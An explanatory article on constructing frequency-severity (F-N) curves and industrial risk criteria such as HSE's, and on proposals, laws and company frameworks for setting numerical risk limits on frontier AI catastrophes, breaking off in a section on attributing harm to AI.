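# Frequency-severity curves for AI catastrophes: how to construct them and compare them with industrial risk limits

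## What a frequency-severity curve and a criterion line are

A frequency-severity curve is a graph of how often analysts expect accidents of different sizes. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the height of the curve at N gives the expected number of events per year that each kill at least N people. Engineers call it an F-N curve, for frequency and number. They draw it for activities that rarely hurt anyone but could kill many people at once, such as chemical works, gas pipelines and railways that carry dangerous goods. Some regulators plot a criterion line on the same graph and call the risk intolerable where the curve rises above that line. There are now proposals to set similar limits for the mass deaths that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, might cause or help people to cause.

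Regulators also limit individual risk, which is the chance per year that one particular person dies. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work activities, set upper limits of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a plant and each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year. The plant might kill one of them every hundred years on average, or all of them at once every 100,000 years on average. Individual risk is the same in both cases, but the F-N curves are very different.

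### Building a curve by hand

The vertical axis shows the exceedance frequency, F(N). To calculate it, an analyst lists the possible accidents, gives each one a frequency and a death toll, and adds up the frequencies of those with N or more deaths.

This example uses an imaginary chemical works with four possible accidents and invented numbers. A tank of toxic gas bursts once in 10,000 years on average. The wind blows towards a housing estate one-fifth of the time and towards a neighbouring factory the rest of the time, so the burst needs two rows in the table. (HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* makes the general point that identical installations in different surroundings have the same hazard range but different consequences.) The works can also have a vapour explosion or a fire in the loading bay.

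| Invented accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | F(N) at that toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas release, wind towards housing | 400 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Gas release, wind towards factory | 80 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 |
| Vapour explosion | 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Loading-bay fire | 3 | 0.002 | 0.0024 |

We add the frequencies starting with the largest toll. Only one accident kills 400 people, so F(400) is its frequency, 0.00002 a year. Two accidents kill 80 or more, so F(80) = 0.00002 + 0.00008 = 0.0001. Adding the explosion gives F(20) = 0.0004, and adding the fire gives F(3) = 0.0024, or about one fatal accident of any size every 417 years. The curve is flat between these tolls because no accident on the list falls there. For example, none kills between 21 and 79 people, so F(50) equals F(80). Beyond 400 deaths, the curve drops to zero. It looks like a staircase descending from left to right,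 and with a longer list of accidents the steps shrink until it looks smooth.

The staircase never rises as N grows, because every accident that kills at least 80 people also kills at least 20, and frequencies are never negative. The height of the curve at 20 deaths is the frequency of accidents that kill at least 20 people, but it is commonly misread as the frequency of accidents that kill exactly 20. That frequency is the height at 20 minus the height of the next step down, or 0.0004 − 0.0001 = 0.0003, which is the figure for the explosion.

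The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths per year, which is the sum of each toll multiplied by its frequency. In TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, the worked example has one accident that kills 10 people with a probability of 0.01 a year and another that kills 100 with a probability of 0.001. Each contributes 0.1, for a total of 0.2 deaths a year. The sum for the imaginary works is 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.0064 + 0.008 = 0.0264 deaths a year, and the least frequent accident contributes the most.

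Both axes are logarithmic, so each factor of ten takes up the same length. A logarithmic scale is used because the values span such a wide range. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Societal Risk Curve* (2007), a plot for proposed disinfection facilities at a sewage treatment works, has a horizontal axis from 1 to 10,000 deaths and a vertical axis from one in a billion to one in a hundred a year. On a linear axis 10 centimetres tall with one in a hundred at the top, a frequency of one in a million would sit a hundredth of a millimetre above zero. But a logarithmic scale makes quantities easy to misjudge. A gap that looks narrow can be a factor of three, and readers can't judge the expected number of deaths from the area under the curve, because the scale squeezes the large tolls together.

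### Frequency and probability

F(N) is a rate, and its unit is "per year". Nothing prevents a rate from exceeding one: a large country may have three fatal rail accidents in a typical year. A probability cannot exceed one. The usual conversion assumes that events strike independently of one another and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Under that assumption the chance of a year without any event that kills N or more people is exp(−F), so the chance of at least one is

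P = 1 − exp(−F).

For the imaginary works, F(3) is 0.0024 and P is 0.002397, so the difference doesn't matter in practice. When F is small, P is lower than F by about F²/2, which is why engineers often use "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably. The gap widens as F grows. P is 0.095 at F = 0.1, 0.63 at F = 1, and 0.95 at F = 3. TU Delft plots annual probability on the vertical axis and treats the two accidents in its example as mutually exclusive so that their probabilities can be added.

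Over a longer period of T years, the formula becomes P = 1 − exp(−F × T). An event with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year has about a 1 per cent chance of happening at least once in 50 years, and a 63 per cent chance in 5,000 years. It could happen in any year, including the first. The formula doesn't hold if one event makes another more likely, as when a successful attack inspires imitators, but F is still the expected number of events per year.

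### The criterion line

A criterion line usually has the form

F(N) = C / N^a.

The constant C is the highest tolerable frequency for events with one or more deaths, because N^a equals 1 when N is 1. The exponent a sets how fast the tolerable frequency falls as the number of deaths grows. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − a log N, so on the F-N plot the formula is a straight line with a slope of −a.

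*Reducing risks, protecting people* gives a single point as the criterion for societal risk from an existing industrial site. HSE proposes to regard the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to "a single major industrial activity", meaning one whose risk analysts assess as a whole, such as a cross-country pipeline or all the chemical manufacturing and storage that one company controls within a site boundary. The limit is therefore per site, and a country with 1,000 sites exactly at the limit should expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years.

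One point does not determine a line, and for other tolls the 2001 document only directs readers to techniques published elsewhere. The slope comes from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for the inspectors of major-hazard sites and has since withdrawn. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, and ALARP for "as low as reasonably practicable".) There HSE assumed that the point lies on a line with a slope of −1. With a = 1, the constant is C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, and the line is

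F(N) = 0.01 / N.

Accidents with 10 or more deaths are then intolerable at frequencies above 1 in 1,000 a year, and accidents with 100 or more deaths at frequencies above 1 in 10,000 a year.

To show how much depends on the slope, the table compares the imaginary works' curve with the line of slope −1 and with a line of slope −2 through the same HSE point. For the line of slope −2, C is 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5. We need to check only the four tolls on the list, because between them the curve is flat while each line falls, so the curve and the line come closest at the right-hand end of each step.

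| Deaths, N | F(N) of the invented works | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.00125 |
| 80 | 0.0001 | 0.000125 | 0.000078 |
| 400 | 0.00002 | 0.000025 | 0.0000031 |

With a slope of −1, the works stays under the limit everywhere, at 72 to 80 per cent of it. With a slope of −2, it exceeds the limit at 80 deaths and reaches more than six times the limit at 400. Both lines are consistent with the only figure in HSE's criterion. If the frequency of the 400-death accident rose from 0.00002 to 0.00003 a year, the curve would also cross the line of slope −1 at 400 deaths, while staying well below 1 in 5,000 at 50 deaths.

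A slope of −1 means that N multiplied by the tolerable frequency is constant. Of the two plants beside the 1,000 residents, one kills a single person every hundred years and the other kills everyone once in 100,000 years, and both curves touch the line 0.01/N. A steeper line treats a single large accident as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small ones. At a slope of −2, the plant that could kill everyone at once would be 20 times over the limit. Whether regulators should build in this aversion to large accidents is disputed. *Societal risk criteria*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, favours neither slope but notes that a steep one discourages designers from choosing plants that could have very large accidents. HSE reported in the COMAH guidance that recent research had questioned explicit mathematical aversion to scale, so it preferred that its inspectors use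 the expected number of deaths per year. Regulators also set the line at different heights, and according to Risktec the upper lines in use around the world differ by a factor of more than 100.

The history of the HSE point explains some of this variety. It goes back to the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgement, and an advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods. TU Delft describe a similar origin for the best-known F-N plot in civil engineering, which a project team drew up for a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay. The team had to convince a regulator that the design was safe enough, so it compared the site with existing engineering works and assumed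 that society accepted their risks.

Both limits are based on risks that people, or at least their governments on their behalf, had already accepted, rather than on a theory of how many deaths are tolerable. Each limit is therefore tied to the kind of activity it came from. HSE says its criterion is directly applicable only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for dam-burst floods or crushes in sports stadiums. It also describes its numerical criteria as guidelines to be used with common sense, and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks.

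### Three regions

HSE's framework for the tolerability of risk, which it first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations, has two boundaries and so three regions.

Risk above the upper boundary is intolerable (the 2001 document also uses "unacceptable"). In principle, HSE would rule out an activity in this region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.

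Below the lower boundary, the risk is broadly acceptable. HSE regards it as insignificant and adequately controlled, and would not usually ask for further measures, although operators must still take any that are reasonably practicable. For individual risk, this boundary is a one in a million chance of death per year. For the F-N plot, HSE assumed in the COMAH guidance that the lower boundary is a factor of 100 below the upper one, which would put it at F(N) = 0.0001/N.

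In between, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. "Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable". It means that society is willing to live with the risk for some benefit, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. Under the COMAH guidance, the operator has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done it. Cost is a good reason only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The imaginary works falls in this middle region. Suppose its operator could eliminate the 400-death accident for the next 25 years. That would prevent 0.008 × 25 = 0.2 expected deaths, worth £330,000 at the £1.65 million per death that HSE used in 2008. The guidance mentions a suggested upper value of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that ratio the operator might have to spend up to £3.3 million. The ratio rises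 towards its upper value as the risk approaches the intolerable boundary.

The upper boundary has less legal force than its name implies. In the COMAH guidance, HSE labelled the top region of the F-N diagram "highly uncomfortable" but stated that its policy at the time was not to enforce risk reduction for purely societal concerns, which arise from the number of people who might die together rather than the danger to any one of them. Operators were to make low-cost or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily and look for larger ones when replacing old plant. HSE still uses the framework. In June 2025 it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

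### What industrial curves rest on

Where accidents are frequent enough, analysts draw the curve from accident records. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does this for rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. For rarer accidents, analysts combine failure data for components such as valves, pumps and alarms to estimate how often each chain of failures would occur, and use physical models of fire, blast and drifting gas to estimate how many people would die.

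So the method can still work when an accident is very rare. No one has 50,000 years of observations from a chemical works, but an analyst can still estimate how often a gas cloud would drift over the housing estate. The analyst multiplies the rate at which tanks burst, which engineers can estimate from many tanks on many sites, by the share of the time that the wind blows towards the estate. This is possible because burst tanks and wind directions have both been observed often enough to count. No AI system has yet caused or enabled a catastrophe with mass deaths, so there is no accident record to plot, and it is far from obvious which parts of such a catastrophe have happened often enough to count. It is therefore unclear whether the curve can be drawn at all.

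## Proposals to set numerical risk limits for AI

Several researchers have nevertheless proposed that AI companies and regulators set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make a detailed case for such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They wrote soon after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat severe risks as intolerable. The promise let companies define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place.

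Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies can test for such abilities, but an ability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

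Koessler and colleagues illustrate risk thresholds with an F-N diagram from an international standard on risk assessment. A threshold can be a single pair of likelihood and severity or several pairs, and they observe that regulators who limit deaths seem to use several pairs much more often than a single pair. The paper doesn't propose a numerical threshold of either kind for AI.

### Direct and indirect use

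A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating the risk before a major decision, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again, and goes ahead only once the estimate is low enough. Other industries usually use risk thresholds this way.

A company can also use a risk threshold indirectly, to help choose its capability thresholds. Analysts set the risk threshold, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then work out which abilities would push the risk over the threshold without added safeguards. The company then tests its models for those abilities. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide which general requirements to impose on power plants.

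Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.0001 a year to the frequency of attacks that kill 1,000 or more people. Analysts estimate that two groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. A model that summarises published methods doubles that chance, which adds 2 × 0.00001 = 0.00002 a year, a fifth of the allowance. A model that can also work out why an attempt is failing raises the chance to 1 in 10,000, which adds 2 × 0.00009 = 0.00018 a year. This exceeds the allowance, so the company makes troubleshooting its capability threshold. Safeguards that stop half of the groups from using the model would reduce the addition to 0.00009 a year, which is low enough to allow a release.

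Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting risk thresholds. The thresholds refer to the harm itself, so companies are less likely to spend effort on abilities that turn out to be harmless. Cyber and biological risks can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which makes it easier to treat them consistently (though they concede that risk estimates without thresholds would achieve this too). A company that commits to a threshold in advance also has less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a regulator who limits the risk needn't prescribe the safeguards, which is useful while the best safeguards are still changing.

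A major argument against numerical risk limits for AI is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There is little data from past incidents, and researchers don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about malicious actors. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, it also has too many consequences for anyone to foresee them all, so regulators would have to specify which ones count toward a limit.

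A company that can't change a fixed limit may be tempted to understate its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask each to judge only one step of an attack. Setting a limit also involves contested value judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

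"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that companies should, for now, base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds, because the results of model tests are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. Risk thresholds may also inform decisions directly, but only as one consideration among several. Exceeding a risk threshold might, for example, oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

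This is sensible, but indirect use doesn't remove the uncertainty. In the invented example, the company can test quite well whether a model is able to troubleshoot, but setting the threshold there still depends on a guess that two groups a year attempt an attack. If four do, the added risk is 0.00018 a year even with safeguards that shut out half of them. That is almost twice the allowance, and no test of the model would reveal it. Indirect use has the advantage that analysts can make the guess before a particular release is at stake, and outsiders can argue about it.

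### Who sets the limit and at what level

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators decide how much risk is acceptable in three ways. Some look at the risks that people already take, some weigh costs against benefits, and most appear to copy the limits of other industries or countries. For individual risk, copying has produced some agreement, and many regulators use one in a million a year. Limits on large accidents vary far more. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, which gives a line with a slope of −2 on a log-log plot. An AI regulator copying an industrial limit would first have to choose an industry and a country, and that choice could change the limit by a factor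 of 100,000.

A cost-benefit analysis would avoid this, but it needs a measure of the benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue to calculate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work for AI, because many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances, may not show up in revenue.

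They would prefer regulators to set the limits, because the harm falls mostly on people outside the company. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reach a similar view by comparing AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four sectors, government agencies define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. As of October 2024, AI companies defined the acceptable risk themselves and decided how to measure it.

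The results differed from company to company. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a threshold for models that would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic's policy at the time was to halt development and deployment of such a model, whereas OpenAI's was to halt deployment but continue development. Behrens and Özcan don't propose a number for AI. Their comparison doesn't imply that a regulator must have one, because Britain's nuclear regulator relies mainly on case-by-case judgements of whether operators have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

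### A limit of zero

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reject any limit above zero for the worst outcomes. Most of them work at SaferAI, which has also developed a method for estimating AI risks. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic and deterministic analysis.

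Probabilistic analysis estimates the likelihood and harm of all credible accidents, and the paper gives a frequency-severity curve as one possible result. Deterministic analysis checks whether a design can withstand a specified accident, however unlikely. An aircraft, for instance, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them.

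Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both kinds of requirement. They also claim that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof of safety against them. On an F-N plot, the criterion line would slope down as usual until it reached some number of deaths, then drop vertically to zero.

The industrial examples don't support a limit of zero, however. A deterministic analysis establishes that a design survives the accidents on a list, given the engineers' assumptions. Reactors that pass can still suffer core damage. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 came from a combination of equipment failures and human errors that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. Besides requiring deterministic tests, regulators limit the frequency of core damage. According to Behrens and Özcan, the US regulator requires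 operators to show only that this frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

Touzet and colleagues explain that AI developers can't compile a complete list of accidents to test a general-purpose model against, because people can use it in countless ways. Models can also find ways around safety rules, and nobody can test a real loss of control to see whether the safeguards hold. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove to be safe. Until that research succeeds, a requirement of zero probability would amount to a ban on any system that might cause the harms in question.

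For other risks, Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers estimate the probability and amount of harm from a system. Regulators then compare the estimates with tolerance levels they have set beforehand and decide whether to allow deployment. This would be direct use in the sense of Koessler and colleagues. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of levels to policymakers.

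### Russell's limit on extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes limiting the risk of human extinction from AI to about 1 in 100 million a year. He argues that regulators already require nuclear meltdowns to be very rare, and that extinction has to be rarer still because it is so much worse.

It is hard to dispute that the limit for extinction should be stricter than nuclear limits, at least if the benefits are comparable, but it is harder to justify Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million a year. Behrens and Özcan give two US limits per reactor-year: 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. Russell's limit is 10,000 times stricter than the first but only 100 times stricter than the second. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If a large release killed 1,000 (an invented figure), extinction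 would kill 8 million times as many people, and a proportional limit would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Nuclear limits therefore don't yield Russell's figure by any obvious calculation. At 1 in 100 million, the expected number of deaths is 80 a year, without counting the loss of all future generations. Someone who gives those generations much weight would want a stricter limit.

Nuclear limits apply to a single reactor and HSE's limit applies to a single site, but a limit on extinction risk makes sense only if it covers all AI systems together. If 100 systems each had a 1 in 100 million chance of causing extinction in a year, the total annual risk would be close to 1 in a million. Under a shared limit, governments would have to agree on how to divide up the allowed risk.

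Even if benefits can't excuse an intolerable risk, they help determine which risks are intolerable. Koessler and colleagues report that when the US regulator set its safety goals, it compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. They add that AI's potential benefits may not be comparable with those of any other industry. A person who expects AI to save many lives could accept Russell's reasoning and still set a higher limit.

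Finally, no developer could show that it met Russell's limit, because there are no data on extinction comparable to the component failure data used to estimate the risk of core damage in nuclear reactors. If developers had to prove compliance, the limit would have much the same effect as a limit of zero.

Russell's limit is a single point, so it gives no guidance on an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. Extending it with a line of slope −1 doesn't help, because the line's constant C would be 80, which would allow an attack with 1,000 or more deaths every twelve and a half years.

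None of these proposals includes a full criterion line for AI. The framework by Koessler and colleagues allows either a line or a point, and Touzet and colleagues want estimates for many scenarios but do not specify the limits. A matrix by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Touzet and colleagues describe, is laid out more like an F-N plot. It combines six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with bands of likelihood. A regulator could turn it into a stepped criterion line by marking the highest tolerable band at each level of severity.

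### Company frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

Company practice is further from numerical limits than these proposals are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and found that companies still mostly use capability thresholds. In the 2025 versions of the company frameworks, reaching one of Meta's thresholds could stop a release or further development, while Anthropic and OpenAI attached specific safety and security standards to theirs. Some frameworks link a capability to a general scenario of harm. This shows that the harm is possible but leaves out much of what determines its likelihood, an omission that Koessler and colleagues criticised in 2024. A scenario cannot be placed on an F-N plot without an estimate of its likelihood.

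Companies also tend to judge each risk separately and often have no stated method for adding the risks up. A limit on an F-N curve applies to the total risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rules for rocket launches, which used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). Regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. An AI company with separate thresholds for biological and cyber risks could stay below both while the combined risk was more than anyone had agreed to accept.

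According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires developers to apply acceptance criteria to their risks and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do, and people who get around the safeguards. Developers must also give their reasons for deploying a model. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often lack the safety margin.

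Under the Code, a developer may express its risk estimate as a probability distribution, as a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, or as a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical". Developers can therefore meet the requirement to estimate risk without stating how often they expect harm to occur. The Code sets out a procedure for accepting or rejecting risks, but no numerical limit that a regulator could plot as a point or a curve.

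### What experts and developers think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The survey went to 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. Every question was optional, and fewer than 120 people answered the last ones. The project also included a public consultation between August and October.

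Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that companies should publicly disclose when a system exceeds one. They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, some possibly based on estimates of the probability and severity of harm. They thought it was difficult to tell when a system exceeds a risk threshold because reliable ways to estimate the risks were lacking, and that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, and so stay below the threshold. They did not agree on how to justify any specific threshold.

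The survey is weak evidence that experts want risk thresholds. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied they were desirable. Some participants questioned the whole approach. Schuett also co-wrote the paper with Koessler that supplied the survey's definition of a threshold. The doubts about estimation deserve more weight, because they came from people who had just answered dozens of questions that presupposed thresholds.

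The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, also objects that reliable estimates are not yet possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complains instead that existing frameworks assume too much confidence.

Both positions start from how little anyone knows about the risks, but the implications depend on who bears the burden of proof. Poor estimates leave a developer free to release a system if a regulator has to show that it is too dangerous, but keep it off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe enough, as the operator of a nuclear plant does. Koessler and colleagues describe the choice as a balance between the errors of holding back a safe system and releasing a dangerous one. They recommend a larger margin of safety the more consequential and irreversible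 the harm is. On that view, the case for placing the burden on developers is strongest for the most severe harms, at the far right of the F-N plot, where the estimates are also least reliable.

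## What counts as one AI catastrophe and how its severity is measured

Plotting even one estimate for AI requires deciding what counts as a single event, which harm to measure and how much of it to attribute to AI. These questions arise less often with chemical plants. When a tank bursts, the time is known, people nearby die within hours or days, and few would dispute the cause. An AI-assisted attack might kill people for years and on every continent, and it might have happened without AI.

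### One event or many

Suppose someone designs a virus with the help of an AI model and releases it once, and the pandemic kills 6 million people over three years. Most people would call this one event because a single act caused it, but an analyst using annual death statistics might record three events of 2 million deaths each. Dating the event by the release avoids counting it three times. F(N) is then the number of releases per year that kill N or more people, counting every resulting death, however late.

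Suppose a criminal group attacks fifty hospitals in a month, and four patients die at each because their treatment is delayed. This could count as one event with 200 deaths or fifty events with four deaths each. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier AI safety law, covers only harm from "a single incident". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft said "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would fairly clearly have included the whole campaign. It is less clear whether fifty break-ins under one plan are a single incident. Statistically, it makes more sense to count them as one event, because attacks by the same group with the same tools aren't independent.

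Deaths caused by a defect in a model are harder to classify as one event or many. Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice kills 300 of its 1 million users over a year, all in separate homes. The deaths have a common cause, but an F-N curve is meant to show how many people die together. If each death is a separate event, the defect adds 300 a year to F(1) and nothing to F(2). Limits on individual risk suit this case better. Each user faces a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, which is three times HSE's upper limit for members of the public.

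The table shows how much the definition of one event matters. In it, a hypothetical attack that kills 1,000 people at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year counts first as one event, then as ten events of 100 deaths each. The two criterion lines are from the chemical works example.

| | One event of 1,000 deaths | Ten events of 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| F(100) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| F(1,000) | 0.00001 | 0 |
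| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest point relative to the line 0.01/N | exactly at the limit | exactly at the limit |
| Highest point relative to the line 0.5/N² | 20 times the limit | twice the limit |

Counting the attack as ten equal events multiplies the frequency by ten and divides the toll of each event by ten, so the corner of the curve moves up and to the left along a line of slope −1. If the limit has the same slope, the split makes no difference, and if the limit is steeper, the split makes it easier to meet. The split makes HSE's single point, 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths, harder to meet, because the frequency rises from 5 to 50 per cent of the limit. A developer could therefore make its risk look lower by splitting events under one rule and merging them under another, unless the regulator fixes the definition in advance. Splitting also makes F misleading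 as a probability. An F(100) of 0.0001 suggests one bad year in 10,000, but all ten events happen together, once in 100,000 years.

### Which harm counts

Lawmakers, companies and governments set very different thresholds for what they call catastrophic or severe. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and single-incident condition, as worded in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" on a much larger scale. The figures below for the 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks to the country, come from the Frontier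 Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

| Text and term | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
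| UK register, "catastrophic" | more than 1,000 killed | tens of billions of pounds in economic damage |

A cyberattack on the water supply that killed 200 people would cause four times the Californian floor of 50 deaths. The UK register rates such an attack only as "moderate", a level that Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes as up to 200 deaths. If F(N) is proportional to 1/N, events with more than 50 deaths are 20 times as frequent as events with more than 1,000, so two analysts who agree on the whole curve but use these different thresholds could give estimates of "the risk of an AI catastrophe" that differ by a factor of 20.

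HSE's criterion also starts at 50 deaths, but HSE attached a frequency to it. The two American laws set a severity threshold but no frequency, referring only to a "foreseeable and material risk". They also count serious injuries, so an incident with 5 deaths and 46 serious injuries would qualify, though a curve of deaths would show it at 5.

The laws exclude some deaths that belong on a general curve for AI. Under the New York text, deaths count only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. If criminals directed the model at every step of the hospital campaign, the deaths would apparently not count. Deaths from lawful federal government activity would not count either. SB 53 also excludes them,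 as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

Even counting deaths can require an estimate. Some of the patients in the attacked hospitals would have died anyway, and doctors may be unable to tell which ones. An analyst would have to compare the number of deaths that month with the number expected, so N has a margin of error. The count also depends on the area it covers. The UK register covers risks to the UK and its interests. If it counts only deaths in the UK, and a pandemic kills the same share of people everywhere, 1,000 deaths on the register's scale mean roughly 120,000 worldwide.

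### Deaths and dollars

Each of these texts joins deaths and money with "or". That works in a legal definition, where an incident has to pass only one of the two tests, but plotting both harms on one axis requires a way to convert between them. Take a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. SB 53 puts $1 billion beside 50 people, or $20 million per person, which would place the attack at 5,000 people. OpenAI's definition implies something like $100 million per person, which would place it at 1,000. Neither text was meant to set a value per person, but an analyst who combines the two harms needs one. HSE's 2008 figure of £1.65 million per death would make £10 billion equivalent to about 6,000 deaths, whereas the UK register puts losses of about that size beside 1,000 deaths.

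The choice can decide whether a risk is tolerable, because the limit 0.01/N is five times stricter at N = 5,000 than at N = 1,000. The comparison would mean little in any case, because HSE based its limit on a judgement about danger to the people living around Canvey Island, and nobody asked what financial loss they would tolerate. Severity also depends on which losses are included. A cyberattack that halts trade for a month could do enormous economic damage, as OpenAI uses the term, but much less damage to property. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage in New York, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary, *New York S 8828*.

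Separate curves for deaths and financial losses are better than one combined curve, and an event that causes both kinds of harm belongs on both. Two curves still leave out some harms, such as disruption to essential services. In 2026 the UK government raised the failure of water infrastructure to "catastrophic" because further analysis had shown much larger effects on these services, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A permanent loss of human control might not appear on either curve.

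### How much of the harm to attribute to AI

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacks killing 1,000 or more people would occur 0.0002 times a year without AI. Ten developers then release one model each, and each release adds 0.00004 a year to that frequency. The total risk is now 0.0006 a year, of which 0.0004 wouldn't exist without AI. The marginal risk of the tenth model, meaning the risk it adds to what was already available, is 0.00004 a year. An analyst could truthfully plot any of these three figures as "the risk from AI".

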